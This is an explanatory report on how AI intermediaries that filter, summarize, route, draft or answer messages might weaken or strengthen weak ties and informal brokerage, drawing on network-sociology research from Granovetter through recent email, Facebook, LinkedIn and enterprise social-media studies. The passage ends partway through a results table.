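# How AI-mediated communication affects informal brokerage and the chance flow of information

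## What are weak ties, brokers and chance encounters, and where does AI come between people?

Informal brokerage means carrying information or making introductions between groups when doing so is nobody's assigned job. For example, an engineer might mention at lunch that another department fixed the same fault last year, or a former colleague might pass on word of a vacancy. People learn many things this way that they didn't know to look for. AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system selects, changes, writes or routes the messages. As it spreads, software affects what passes through some of the channels that informal brokers use, and chatbots answer questions that people used to ask each other. This could reduce the links between groups or add to them, and a theory of such networks that sociologists developed almost fifty years before chatbots arrived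 can help us study which.

### From triangles to bridges

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, defined the strength of a tie between two people as a combination of the time they spend together, the emotional intensity of the tie, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Later researchers mostly use something easier to count, roughly how often two people interact or how many contacts they share, and call a tie weak when that number is low.

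If A has strong ties to both B and C, then B and C will probably get to know each other, a tendency called triadic closure. One reason is time. If A spends 60% of the day with B and 40% with C, and the two arrangements are independent, all three are in the same place 24% of the day. Close friends also tend to be alike, so B and C probably resemble each other. And it is awkward to be on bad terms with a good friend's good friend. Triangles in which A is close to both while B and C remain strangers should therefore be rare. Granovetter cited an analysis by the sociologist James Davis of 651 charts of who named whom as a friend. In 90% of them, triangles with two mutual choices and one missing link appeared less often than expected by chance. Granovetter then deliberately exaggerated by assuming that such a triangle never occurs.

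A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people. If A has strong ties to both B and C, then by closure B and C know each other, so A can also reach B through C and the A–B tie is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which rarely happens outside very small groups. Bridges are therefore almost always weak ties, though many weak ties are not bridges. In a large network there is nearly always another, longer path between two people, so Granovetter extended the argument to local bridges, which are ties between two people who have no contact in common. The other path between them may be too long for news to get through.

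If you tell a rumour to all your close friends and they do the same, many people will hear it two or three times, because close friends share friends. Such repeated information is redundant, because the hearer would have received it anyway. A weak tie is more likely to lead outside the circle, to people who know other things, so new information should tend to arrive through weak ties. Later research has contested this last step, and *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, a study of a company's email, concluded that "it depends".

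A single tie can be the only connection between two groups. Suppose there are two groups of five people, and everybody knows everybody else in their own group. Each group has ten ties, which makes twenty in all. One more tie connects A in the first group to B in the second. If two members of the first group other than A stop talking, each can still reach the other through any of three colleagues, and nobody else's routes change. If A and a colleague in the first group stop talking, the colleague's path to the second group gets one step longer, but nobody is cut off. But if A and B lose touch, nobody in one group can reach anybody in the other. This disconnects 25 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten people.

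Counting ties alone would not distinguish these cases, because density, the share of possible ties that exist, drops from 0.47 to 0.44 whichever tie is lost. Someone counting hours or messages might miss the loss of the bridge altogether, since A and B seldom spoke.

Granovetter's evidence was modest. He interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 27.8% once a year or less, and 55.6% something in between. The middle band is wide enough to include contacts seen every week. Granovetter also reported an objection from a colleague, Donald Light, that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job tips might come through weak ties simply because there are more of them. Granovetter had no baseline data to settle this, but he replied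 that close friends are keener to help, which should have made up for their smaller number.

The same paper includes two older data sets on how far weak ties reach. In one of the chain experiments associated with the psychologist Stanley Milgram, white Americans had to forward a booklet towards a black stranger through people they knew personally. Half of the chains reached the target when the first handover from a white to a black participant went to an "acquaintance", compared with 26% when it went to a "friend". In a Michigan junior high school, 851 pupils ranked their eight best friends, and tracing outward through seventh and eighth choices reached more pupils than tracing through first and second choices. Both results show that weak ties reach further, but they don't measure whether the information that comes back through those ties is new.

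### Structural holes and how to measure them

In a 1992 book, the sociologist Ronald Burt focused on the gaps crossed by the ties Granovetter had studied. A structural hole is a gap between two people or groups who are not directly connected, and a broker is someone whose contacts span it. *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning*, a 2026 paper on Burt's measure, quotes his definition of a hole as a "separation between nonredundant contacts", where two contacts are redundant to the extent that they have a strong relationship with each other. In Burt's theory, the broker benefits by hearing from both sides and having some control over who deals with whom. In the ten-person example, A and B are the brokers.

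Burt also supplied a number, called constraint, for how far a person lacks such openings. The documentation of igraph, a software package for network analysis, gives it as

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here i is the person, j stands for each contact in turn, and q runs over the other contacts. The term p_ij is the share of i's interaction that goes to j. The product p_iq p_qj is the share that goes to q multiplied by the share of q's own interaction that goes to j, so it measures i's indirect involvement with j through q. The bracket is i's total involvement with j, direct and indirect. Squaring the brackets before adding them makes the score high when a few people, or people who all deal with each other, account for all of i's interaction.

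For someone who divides time equally among three contacts, every p_ij is 1/3. If the contacts are strangers to one another, the products are all zero, and constraint is 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.33. If all three know one another and each also divides time equally, then each contact can be reached through the other two, and each of those routes adds 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The bracket becomes 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, its square is 25/81, and the sum over the three contacts is about 0.93. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

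| Number of contacts | Which contacts know each other | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.33 |
| 3 | one pair | 0.61 |
| 3 | all | 0.93 |
| 6 | none | 0.17 |
| 6 | all | 0.56 |

A lower score is supposed to mean a better position. In the ten-person network, A scores about 0.53 and an ordinary member of the same group about 0.73, as they should. But in two other rows of the table, the number of contacts affects the score more than the pattern of ties among them. A person with six contacts who all know one another spans no holes and scores 0.56. A person with three contacts, two of whom know each other, spans two holes but gets a worse score, 0.61.

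*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* finds that this is usual. Across more than 80,000 simulated networks, constraint varied overwhelmingly with how many contacts people had and how evenly they spread their time among them, and hardly at all with whether the contacts knew one another. Replications of two published studies showed the same pattern. Earlier work by Martin Everett and Stephen Borgatti had shown that constraint is not always highest when all the contacts know one another. With ten contacts, it is 0.36 in that case, but 0.41 if one contact knows all the others and the others don't know one another. These findings don't refute Burt's theory, and the paper takes no position on it. But they do mean that if a study reports a change in constraint after a company adopts a new tool, the tool may only have changed how many people its users talk to.

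### Chance encounters

Some of the job changers Granovetter studied heard about their new job from someone they had lost touch with and then happened to run into. Network structure shows where unfamiliar information could come from, but not whether two people will meet or whether the meeting will lead to anything.

Serendipitous information is useful information that the receiver was not looking for. Agarwal, in *Towards a definition of serendipity in information behaviour*, includes finds made while looking for something else. Serendipity involves more than luck, and Copeland recalls that Horace Walpole, who invented the word, spoke of "accident and sagacity". *Towards a theory of serendipity* (Busch, 2022), a review of management research, names surprise, value and agency as its necessary conditions, where agency means that somebody has to act on the surprise. This report separates three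 events: encountering something unsought, noticing that it is worth something, and deciding to follow it up.

The events can lie days or years apart. Makri and Blandford (2012), in *Coming across information serendipitously*, interviewed 28 researchers about memorable cases. One interviewee, a Master's student in computational musicology, had a deadline approaching and no theoretical angle for his thesis. While searching around the topic, he found an article by Bruno Latour, from a discipline he had not known existed. He saw the connection to his own findings only a few days later, then went back, read the article thoroughly and made it central to his thesis. Another interviewee got talking to a stranger in a Moscow bar who needed a job in the city, and the interviewee's company was hiring.

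Each step can fail. Interviewees said they were less willing to follow things up when tired, stressed or short of time. One said people are often narrow "because they don't have enough time to follow up on other things". The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because people don't remember the connections they missed. Still, the sequence matters for judging any technology. A system that doubles the number of unexpected items on someone's screen increases only the encounters, and may make follow-up less likely if it also leaves the person more hurried.

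### Five ways for AI to stand in between

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their job every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's continuing survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reported from Gallup's second-quarter survey that users turn to AI most often for writing, research and problem-solving. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) noted that most people who use AI frequently report no change in collaboration, though such a general question could easily miss the loss of one rarely used bridge.

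An AI intermediary is any AI system that stands between a person and a human source of information, including one that answers in that source's place. IFOW's *How AI is reshaping social structures* (2025), an essay by the sociologist Canhui Liu, describes AI agents that schedule meetings, reply to email and triage information as closer to members of the network than to tools. This description combines at least five functions (filtering, summarizing, routing, drafting and answering) that act on different links. What follows is deduced from the theory, with A and B still in their two groups, and measurement could overturn any of it.

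Filtering determines which messages or people get a reader's attention. B writes to A twice a year, while A's own group writes daily. A filter that learns from A's past replies has almost no data on B and may well rank B's message low. The tie between A and B still exists, but its bandwidth (the amount of information it carries in a given time) falls towards zero. Designers could also use filtering to remove redundant messages, such as the fourth and fifth copies of the group's own news. The tie to B would be the most likely to benefit.

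A summary does pass on some information from B, but it may leave out asides. A summarizer keeps what it predicts the reader will want, and serendipitous information is by definition something the reader was not looking for. If the summary also drops the name of whoever made a remark, the reader may get the idea but lose the chance to form a tie with the person behind it. But hardly anyone reads forty pages of another department's minutes, so a half-page summary might carry news across a structural hole that no human contact spans.

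Routing means choosing who receives a message or question, or suggesting whom to approach. It can create new ties, and its effect depends on which ones. A system that proposes friends of friends speeds up triadic closure and adds links inside groups that already have plenty. If it instead sends a question from A's colleague straight to someone in B's group, it builds a second bridge, and the two groups no longer depend on A and B staying in touch. But such questions then stop passing through A, who loses track of what each group needs.

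With AI drafting, a person still chooses the recipient, but the AI writes the message. This should help weak ties most, because people often don't write to a half-forgotten acquaintance when composing the message takes effort. But the recipient could also take that effort as a sign of how much the sender cared. Once sounding warm takes no effort, the recipient has less reason to answer, and the growing number of easily written messages gives everyone a stronger reason to install a filter.

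When an AI answers in a person's place, it removes a reason for two people to talk. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, explain that asking a chatbot privately is attractive because asking a colleague reveals a gap in one's competence and leaves one owing a favour. In their experiment, scenarios that included AI lowered people's stated intention to ask colleagues for help. Granovetter counts exchanged favours among the four components of tie strength, so a tie that nobody uses should weaken. If the question would have gone to a close colleague, the network loses little, for the same reason that cutting a tie inside the group did little damage. If it would have gone to B, the asker misses whatever B might have added unprompted, and B never finds out what the other group is working on. Someone who had no path to B loses nothing by asking the AI, and may get an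 answer that nobody in the group could have given.

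## When do weak ties and brokers deliver new information?

Losing the tie between A and B matters only if B tells A things that A's colleagues don't. Granovetter inferred that B does so from B's position in the network, and most later researchers made the same kind of inference. They mapped who knew whom, compared the maps with pay or promotions, and assumed that information explained any correlation. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, quote Burt's remark that the information "is almost never observed". They examined it directly in an executive recruiting firm's email and found that a person's varied contacts know different things but say less.

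### Varied contacts say less

People talk more to close contacts, who are more willing to help, understand better what the other person needs and share enough background to explain something complicated. Bandwidth should therefore fall as a network becomes more varied. To show how this affects how much new information people get, Aral and Van Alstyne imagine two people, Alex and Beth. Alex has two acquaintances who don't know each other. Each knows four things that the other doesn't and tells Alex two of them, so he hears four new things. Beth has two close friends who know the same four things, and each tells her three. The first friend's three are all new, and the second friend mentions the remaining one with probability 3/4, so Beth hears 3.75 new things on average. Alex hears slightly more, but small changes to the example reverse the result.

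| Case | New items for Alex (weak ties) | New items for Beth (strong ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex's contacts tell him one thing each, Beth's tell her four | 2 | 4 |
| Alex's two contacts know half the same things | 3 | 3.75 |
| Every contact knows 12 things | 4 | 5.25 |
| Everything the contacts know changes between Beth's two conversations | 4 | 6 |

The 3 in the third row is calculated as if Alex already knew everything the first contact knows, even what that contact never mentioned. If only what Alex has actually heard counts as already known, the figure is 3.5, which is still less than Beth gets.

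If Beth's two friends each pass on B of the same T items, she can expect 2B − B²/T new ones, where B²/T is the expected number of repeats. With B = 3, she overtakes Alex once her friends know five items instead of four. But if what they know never changes, she can't hear more than T items, however much they talk.

Bridging ties bring less new information than strong ones when the distant contacts know much the same things as one another, when everybody knows about many topics, or when information changes quickly. A roofer can rely on acquaintances to mention work, because a roof needs repair about once in twenty years. Traders looking for price differences need contacts they talk to constantly, and those contacts may have new information every time even if they all know one another.

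The recruiting firm had 14 offices across the United States. Aral and Van Alstyne collected more than 125,000 messages over ten months between 2002 and 2004, with the consent of 87% of eligible employees. They turned each message into a list of keyword frequencies to calculate how much any two messages differed in topic. They measured the variety of a person's network as one minus Burt's constraint, and bandwidth as the number of messages received per contact in a month.

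When a recruiter's network became more varied by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), bandwidth fell by 21% on average. Varied networks brought a wider range of topics, but bandwidth was much more strongly associated with the total amount of new information. An increase of one standard deviation in bandwidth was associated with an increase of 0.35 standard deviations in new information, compared with 0.07 for network variety.

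The comparison of totals is weaker evidence than it looks. Aral and Van Alstyne calculated total new information by multiplying the spread of topics by the number of messages, and the result correlated at 0.98 with the number of messages. Bandwidth is the number of messages per contact, so a recruiter who got more mail from each contact scored higher on new information almost by definition. The same doubt applies to the test of the three conditions, because all three changed the total as predicted but none detectably changed the spread of topics. The fall in bandwidth itself doesn't have this problem.

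Recruiters who received one standard deviation more new information also brought in just over $2,900 more in monthly revenue. Above the average level, however, additional new information was associated with lower revenue. Aral and Van Alstyne don't claim that the information caused the revenue, since successful recruiters may attract more new information.

### Three kinds of novelty

It isn't obvious whether a message with two new facts, both close to things you already know, is more novel than a message with one fact unlike anything you have come across. Aral and Dhillon's *Unpacking Novelty*, the working paper behind *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, uses this puzzle to divide novelty into three kinds. Diversity is the spread of topics in what somebody sends. Non-redundancy is the amount of information a contact adds beyond what the other contacts also sent. Uniqueness is the average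 distance in topic between one contact's messages and those of each other contact. A colleague who writes about accounting, IT and the office party scores high on diversity. One who writes only about sport, when nobody else does, scores low on diversity but high on uniqueness.

They applied these measures to a company that translates, dubs and subtitles films and games, where employees often have to find out how people in another country currently talk. The data were two million emails that 232 employees sent and received in 2010. Software replaced every keyword with a code to protect privacy. A statistical method then sorted the coded words into 50 topics by which ones tended to occur together, and described each email as a mixture of those topics.

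The trade-off appeared again, as people with less varied networks received more messages per contact. Aral and Dhillon also compared individual ties. A tie that carried one standard deviation more messages delivered 0.35 standard deviations more diversity and 0.19 more non-redundant information, but 0.09 less uniqueness. Uniqueness was also lower when more of the two people's communication ran through shared contacts. So strong ties brought more new information and a wider range of it, while weak ties brought the information most unlike the rest of the inbox, usually on few topics. The uniqueness effect is small, and the full equation used to estimate it explains about 3% of the variation between ties.

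The evidence is less clear for a person's contacts taken together. Each additional standard deviation of constraint was associated with 0.61 less diversity and 0.28 less non-redundant information, as Burt would predict. But the 0.28 figure comes from an equation that omits the number of contacts, and the effect of constraint nearly disappeared when that number was included. Aral and Dhillon attribute this to the close correlation between constraint and the number of contacts. The effect would also shrink if constraint mostly reflects how many contacts people have, as the simulations in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* suggest.

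They also asked what adds to knowledge over time, by comparing each month's information with what the person had already received. When they assumed that people forget nothing, a fall in constraint was associated with much more new information than an equal rise in bandwidth (0.74 against 0.31 standard deviations). They conclude that weak bridging ties contribute most in the long run, because a remote topic is less likely to repeat earlier information. This equation also leaves out the number of contacts, so it can't separate the effect of bridging ties from the effect of having more ties.

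Still, the division changes what a researcher should look for after a company installs an AI intermediary. If A stops hearing from B, the total amount of information and the range of topics in A's inbox may barely change. The loss would be easiest to see in the uniqueness of the information A receives.

### The paradox of weak ties

Researchers can read what people say in emails but seldom learn whether it was useful, whereas with jobs they can see that somebody was hired but not what anybody said. Gee, Jones and Burke (2017), in *Social Networks and Labor Markets*, used data on six million Facebook users in the United States. They couldn't observe help directly, so they looked for "sequential jobs", in which a user joined an employer at least a year after a friend had, and the two had already been Facebook friends for a year. About 400,000 users had a sequential job, according to the researchers'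 account on PsyPost. They sampled about 1,200 of these users and compared the friend at the new workplace with all the user's other friends, about a million pairs in total.

In *How strong and weak ties help you find a job*, Burke, Jones and Gee (2016) found that most people got work through a weak tie, yet a single strong tie was more likely to lead to a job than a single weak one. These "seemingly contradictory" results, known as the paradox of weak ties, can both be true because people have many more weak ties than strong ones. More than 90% of the Facebook ties in the study were weak by its measure (Tufts Now, *Social Networks and the Job Hunt*, 2016). If someone has 280 weak ties, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a job, and 20 strong ties, each with a 1 in 200 chance, about three quarters of the jobs will come through weak ties, even though each strong tie is five times as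 likely to lead to one.

Gee, Jones and colleagues (2017) extended the question beyond the United States in *The paradox of weak ties in 55 countries*. The value of a single strong tie varied widely between countries and was twice as high in South Africa as in Sweden, according to Tufts Now's *Which Facebook "friends" help most when looking for a job?* (2017). Gee advised job seekers in very unequal countries to rely on a close friend.

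These results strengthened Donald Light's old objection to Granovetter, that weak ties supply most job tips only because there are so many of them. But the results are correlations. Close friends tend to have similar training and live in the same places, so two friends who are electricians from the same town may end up at the same firm without ever discussing it. The Facebook method would count that as help from a strong tie.

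### The LinkedIn experiments

A better test needs ties that people acquire partly by chance. LinkedIn created millions of them while adjusting "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts. Its algorithm combines predictions of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will then interact. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned members to different versions of the algorithm, some of which favoured people with many mutual contacts and others people with few. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) later analysed the results in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*.

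Rajkumar and colleagues used two waves. The first, in 2015, involved over 4 million members, nearly all in the United States, who formed more than 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered over 16 million members worldwide, about 2 billion new connections, 70 million job applications and 600,000 new jobs. They defined a "job transmission" much as the Facebook studies had. It occurred when one person joined a company at least a year after a contact did, and the two had by then been connected for at least a year.

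They measured tie strength in two ways. One was the number of messages two people exchanged. The other was the overlap between their contacts:

strength_ij = M_ij / (D_i + D_j − M_ij − 2)

M_ij is the number of mutual contacts of members i and j, and D_i and D_j are their total numbers of contacts. The denominator counts everyone connected to at least one of them, except the pair themselves. If i has 300 contacts, j has 200 and they share 20, the tie strength is 20/478, or about 0.04. If they each have 50 contacts and share 20, it is 20/78, or about 0.26. A tie counted as weak if its strength fell below the median.

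LinkedIn couldn't make anybody accept a suggested connection, and people who accept many may be more ambitious or sociable than others. Rajkumar and colleagues dealt with this by using instrumental variables. They first estimated how many extra weak and strong ties each version of the algorithm caused, then checked whether job moves followed those differences, ignoring all other variation in people's networks. Users were assigned to versions at random, so ambition can't explain the result. Some versions changed the mix of weak and strong ties while leaving the total about the same, which helped separate the effect of tie strength from the effect of having more contacts.

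The method fails if the algorithm affected jobs in some other way. The experiments did not alter LinkedIn's job recommendations or search rankings, and Rajkumar and colleagues found no considerable change in how much members posted, commented or sent messages.

Correlations calculated without the random assignment showed the Facebook pattern again, with stronger ties more often leading to jobs. The experimental estimates reversed it. When tie strength was measured by mutual contacts, the relationship was an inverted U, with each extra contact making a job transmission more likely up to about ten and less likely after that. When it was measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest least, with little difference in between. The result for mutual contacts is somewhat cleaner because researchers could count them before two people connected. They could count messages only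 afterwards, when the pair had already chosen how much to talk.

This resolves the paradox, at least on LinkedIn. The estimates measure the effect of adding one tie, so the number of weak ties can't explain them. Strong ties probably looked better because people who are close resemble each other, and because of other differences that the random assignment removes.

The inverted U also complicates Granovetter's theory. On this evidence, the best source of jobs is a new contact who has some connection to the member's circle but is not central to it, rather than a local bridge, a tie with no mutual contacts. Perhaps someone with that connection knows enough about the member to see which opening would suit them, whereas a complete stranger may have more unfamiliar news but not know which part of it the member needs.

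The effect also varied by industry. The 2019 wave was too recent for Rajkumar and colleagues to follow people into new jobs, so they counted job applications in the following three months. Weak ties increased applications more than strong ties did in industries that use more information technology and software, use more robots, or are better suited to AI and remote work. Strong ties led to more applications in industries with less software and fewer robots. This seems at odds with Aral and Van Alstyne's third condition, since digital industries presumably change faster, which should favour strong ties. One possible reason is that a vacancy takes little bandwidth to pass on.

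Members who saw the experimental suggestions were slightly younger than other LinkedIn members and looked for jobs more actively. Also, a new LinkedIn connection is not always a new acquaintance, since some pairs had surely known each other for years before the site suggested they connect.

### Choosing what to send to whom

An email usually goes to people the sender has picked, while a post on a social media timeline goes to everyone who follows the sender. Huang, Yuan and Ji (2024), in *"The Strength of Weak Ties" Varies Across Viral Channels*, compared private messages with timeline posts on a platform with more than a billion users, which they could not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. They followed the articles that 500,000 users shared during March and April 2021, about 570,000 times in private messages and 8.7 million times on timelines. The timeline showed posts in chronological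 order, so no ranking algorithm affected what people saw. They measured the strength of a tie by how many chat groups two people had in common, and counted an article as received only if the recipient opened it.

Weak ties brought more new information than strong ties on timelines, as Granovetter's argument predicts, but not in private messages. Private messages brought more new information overall than timelines did, although they came from stronger ties. An article that arrived privately was 19% more likely to be on a topic none of the recipient's other contacts had sent, and 41% more likely to come from a source none of them had used.

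People's choices about what to share and open seem to explain this. Over 60% of what users posted to everyone matched their own past interests, which their close friends probably shared. In private messages, users strayed further from those interests, presumably to suit the recipient, and they sent closer contacts a more varied selection. Recipients were generally less likely to open unfamiliar material, but this reluctance was weaker when a close contact sent it privately.

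The measure may explain part of the gap between the channels. Huang and colleagues divided the number of unique topics by the number of articles sent, so a contact who shares forty articles on five topics scores lower than one who shares a single unusual article. They report that their findings held when they checked for the different numbers of articles in the two channels. Even if the gap is smaller than it appears, the result matters for informal brokerage, because much of a go-between's work is thinking of one particular person who could use a piece of news.

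### From vacancies to ideas

Job moves are useful to study because researchers can count them, but news of a vacancy is unusually simple. It fits in a sentence, almost anyone can understand it, and hearing it once is enough. Many ideas are harder to pass on. In an example that Aral and Van Alstyne base on work by Morten Hansen, an infrequent contact can easily tell an engineer that a useful piece of software exists, but the engineer may also need instructions, context and someone willing to help. The LinkedIn experiments tested something closer to telling the engineer that the software exists.

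They also didn't observe what anybody said. A new contact may have mentioned a vacancy, recommended the job seeker to a manager, or just listed an employer on a profile. The extra applications are indirect evidence that information played a part, since people usually apply before a recommendation can get them hired.

Moreover, most applicants were looking for work, and a contact who is good at meeting a known need may not be the one who supplies an unexpected idea. Unlike an idea, a job that goes to one person is unavailable to others, so more job moves through weak ties need not mean that people know more overall. An engineer can learn how another department fixed a fault without taking anything away from that department.

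Aral and Van Alstyne review studies of ideas themselves, which have mixed results. Burt asked supply chain managers to name the one thing they would change about their company's supply chain, in 2,000 characters or less. Peers gave higher marks to the answers of managers whose contacts spanned structural holes. In an automotive engineering firm, however, David Obstfeld found that people who brought their contacts together promoted innovation more than people who kept them apart. Aral and Van Alstyne speculate that complexity explains the difference, because a broker can pick up a good idea that fits in a paragraph, while a new design needs many people to exchange a lot of detail.

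## What did email and workplace social media do to weak ties?

In the 1980s, email made it less necessary for employees to know whom to ask for help. They could send a question to a distribution list, an address that forwards each message to everyone on it, without knowing who would read it. Feldman (1987), in *Electronic Mail and Weak Ties in Organizations*, argued that these lists connected people who would otherwise not have shared information.

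### Strangers on distribution lists

*Social Impacts of Electronic Mail in Organizations* (Garton and Wellman, 1993), a review of the early research, describes Feldman's study of a company that made office systems. Most messages went to distribution lists, and almost half of these came from people the recipients did not know. Sixty per cent of the messages would not have arrived without email. These messages were also more likely to come from someone in a distant place or a distant part of the organization.

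Feldman's explanation is that email reduced the effort of finding people with common interests, both for the person searching and for the people found. Without a mailing list, an engineer has to ask around, and everyone asked loses some time, even those who can't help. With a list on the right subject, the engineer writes once, and anyone who can't help deletes the message.

Sproull and Kiesler's *Reducing Social Context Cues* (1986) studied a Fortune 500 company and found that much of the information in its email would not have been sent any other way. Finholt and Sproull's *Electronic Groups at Work* (1990) describes a large corporation where 700 mailing lists accounted for 80% of the email employees received each day. According to Garton and Wellman, 58% of the list messages came from strangers and 68% from outside the recipient's building. The voluntary lists, many of them just for fun,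 were five times larger than the mandatory ones, had members in more places and drew more replies.

These studies partly depend on people's guesses about what they would have heard without email, and the messages they would have missed may not have been needed by anyone. A field experiment by Bikson and Eveland, also reviewed by Garton and Wellman, does not rely on such guesses. It split 79 men from a large corporation, some retired and some still employed, into two groups and gave only one group email. Retirees in the email group recognized less than 10% of their fellow members at the start and over 90% at the end. The share of members they were in touch with over two weeks rose from under 20% to over 50%, but stayed below 10% for retirees in the other group. However, these men were working on a project together, so the experiment shows that email can turn nominal colleagues into acquaintances,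 which is easier than connecting people who have no reason to meet.

It is also unclear whether email added to other contact or replaced it. One study in the review found that groups with email communicated more overall. In another, heavy email users spent less time in meetings and on the phone.

### Why strangers answered

Strangers on a company network have no obligation to answer a colleague's question and can ignore it unnoticed. *The kindness of strangers* (Constant, Sproull and Kiesler, 1996) examined whether they would help anyway, and whether their help would be useful. The study surveyed employees of a global computer manufacturer who sought technical advice over the company's network, as well as those who replied. The strangers gave useful advice and solved the askers' problems.

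Constant and colleagues predicted that goodwill towards the company could replace friendship or the hope of a returned favour, and their data supported this. Advice was more useful when the people giving it wanted to help the organization and had knowledge or other resources specific to the firm. The data also gave some support to the idea that a more varied set of helpers gives better advice.

Visibility may be another reason people helped each other online. Wellman, Salaff and colleagues (1996), in *Computer Networks as Social Networks*, compare online helpers with bystanders in the street, who often leave it to one another to step in. Someone who reads a request alone at a screen can't see who else has read it and may feel like the only person able to help. But the whole group sees the reply, so the helper earns respect and other members learn that people in the group help each other.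 This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody had compared public requests with private ones.

Visible exchanges also reach people who didn't ask for the information. Wellman and colleagues note that messages spread to new circles when readers forward them, and that information people find by accident can help them prevent problems.

The manufacturer was a favourable place to ask public questions. Its employees knew about computers, and Constant and colleagues give the company's culture some of the credit for the help people gave. In a firm where colleagues compete for the same promotion, an employee might get fewer answers or might not dare to ask.

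### When better search narrows contacts

Feldman valued email because it helped people with common interests find each other. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson pointed out in *Electronic Communities* (1997), later published in a new version as *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005), that the same ability can divide groups. They argued that a network may put millions of people within reach, but people only have enough attention to keep up with a few, so each new contact tends to displace an old one. Geography used to determine much of who those contacts were, and when it no longer does, people choose them according to their own preferences.

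In the model, each person begins with knowledge of one topic and has a fixed number of channels, meaning contacts they can attend to at once. Every contact adds knowledge of that contact's topic. A person's profile P is the list of how much they have access to on each topic, and the similarity of two people i and j is

S_ij = (P_i · P_j) / (‖P_i‖ ‖P_j‖)

The top line multiplies the two people's amounts for each topic and adds the results. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the two profiles, so that only the mix of topics matters. The result is 1 if the mixes are identical and 0 if the two people have no topic in common.

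Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson use Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker as an example. Each has three channels, and each profile counts a person's sources of knowledge about baking, brewing and butchery, in that order. In a mixed village where everyone talks to one person from each trade, the baker's profile is (2, 1, 1), which is the baker's own knowledge plus three contacts. The brewer's is (1, 2, 1), so their similarity is (2 + 2 + 1)/6, or about 0.83.

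| Contacts of the baker and the brewer | Baker's profile | Brewer's profile | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each trade | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 0.83 |
| Two from their own trade, one from the other's | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | 0.60 |
| Three from their own trade | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 0 |

If bakers prefer to talk to other bakers, a good search tool narrows their contacts, and a baker learns more about bread and nothing about beer. But if a baker and a brewer start in separate villages where everyone shares their trade, and both are curious about other trades, the same tool broadens their contacts. The effect depends on whether people's tastes are narrower or broader than the mix of people around them. Contacts can narrow even if nobody dislikes outsiders. Someone who chooses a dozen communities also ends up with less variety if they would have run into several dozen by living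 among neighbours.

In the paper's illustration, twelve people with three kinds of knowledge first talk to whoever is nearby, then seek out people anywhere who share their kind of knowledge. The average similarity between pairs falls from 0.77 to 0.27, and the remaining similarity comes entirely from the 18 of 66 possible pairs who have the same kind of knowledge. An index of separation, which is 0 when everyone belongs to every community and 1 when no two communities share a member, rises from 0.35 to 1.

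More attention doesn't necessarily widen people's contacts. If the baker could manage six contacts instead of three but chose six bakers, similarity to the brewer would still be zero. A tool that saves people time would therefore widen their contacts only if they used that time to look outside their own group. Curiosity may not be enough either, because other people's attention is also limited. If the best-informed people fill their channels with each other, even curious outsiders can't reach them.

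A group can lose out even if everyone in it is content with their own choice. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes recognized that their formula for pricing stock options was an equation physicists had used to describe heat for more than a century. Before someone makes such a connection, people in the two fields have little reason to seek each other out, and it is hard to sell information to someone who can't judge its value without seeing it. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson conclude that people may mix less than would be good for everybody.

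The model contains no data on what people prefer, and it assumes that every contact passes on equally useful knowledge. Still, it reveals an ambiguity in the early email studies, because a stranger in another department may not be a source of unfamiliar ideas. Two engineers in different buildings who meet through an email list about the same machine may well form a local bridge, but they may already know much the same things because they share the interest that brought them together.

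### Ninety-nine companies add a social network

The early studies looked at one organization at a time and seldom had a comparison group. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri, 2025) includes a comparison group and covers 99 companies that suddenly started using Engage, Microsoft's social network for employees, during 2022 and early 2023. Employees post to Engage, and colleagues can view, like or answer the posts. All three researchers worked at Microsoft at the time.

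The researchers mapped each company's communication every week, combining email, chat and Engage. They counted a tie from one employee to another if the second read something the first had written. They then compared how ties changed after a company adopted Engage with how they changed over the same weeks in companies that had not yet adopted it. If ties grew by 10% in the adopting companies and 2% in the others, they would attribute roughly 8% to Engage. The number of ties had followed the same trend in both sets of companies before adoption, which supports the comparison. However, if management launched Engage and a campaign of company-wide announcements in the same week, this method couldn't separate their effects.

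| Measure | What it means | Average change over 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Total ties | All links, counting heavily used ones for more | +7.8% |
| Distinct ties | Links between different people, each counted once | +12.4% |
| Pre-existing ties | Communication between pairs already in touch at the start of the study | +1.7%, not distinguishable from zero |
| One-to-many ties | Group emails and chats, and views of Engage posts | +14.3% |
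| One-to-one ties | Private messages, and replies or reactions on Engage | +1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Reciprocal ties | Pairs who each read something by the other | +6.2% |
| Embeddedness | The share of possible mutual contacts that two linked people actually have | −3.5 percentage points |

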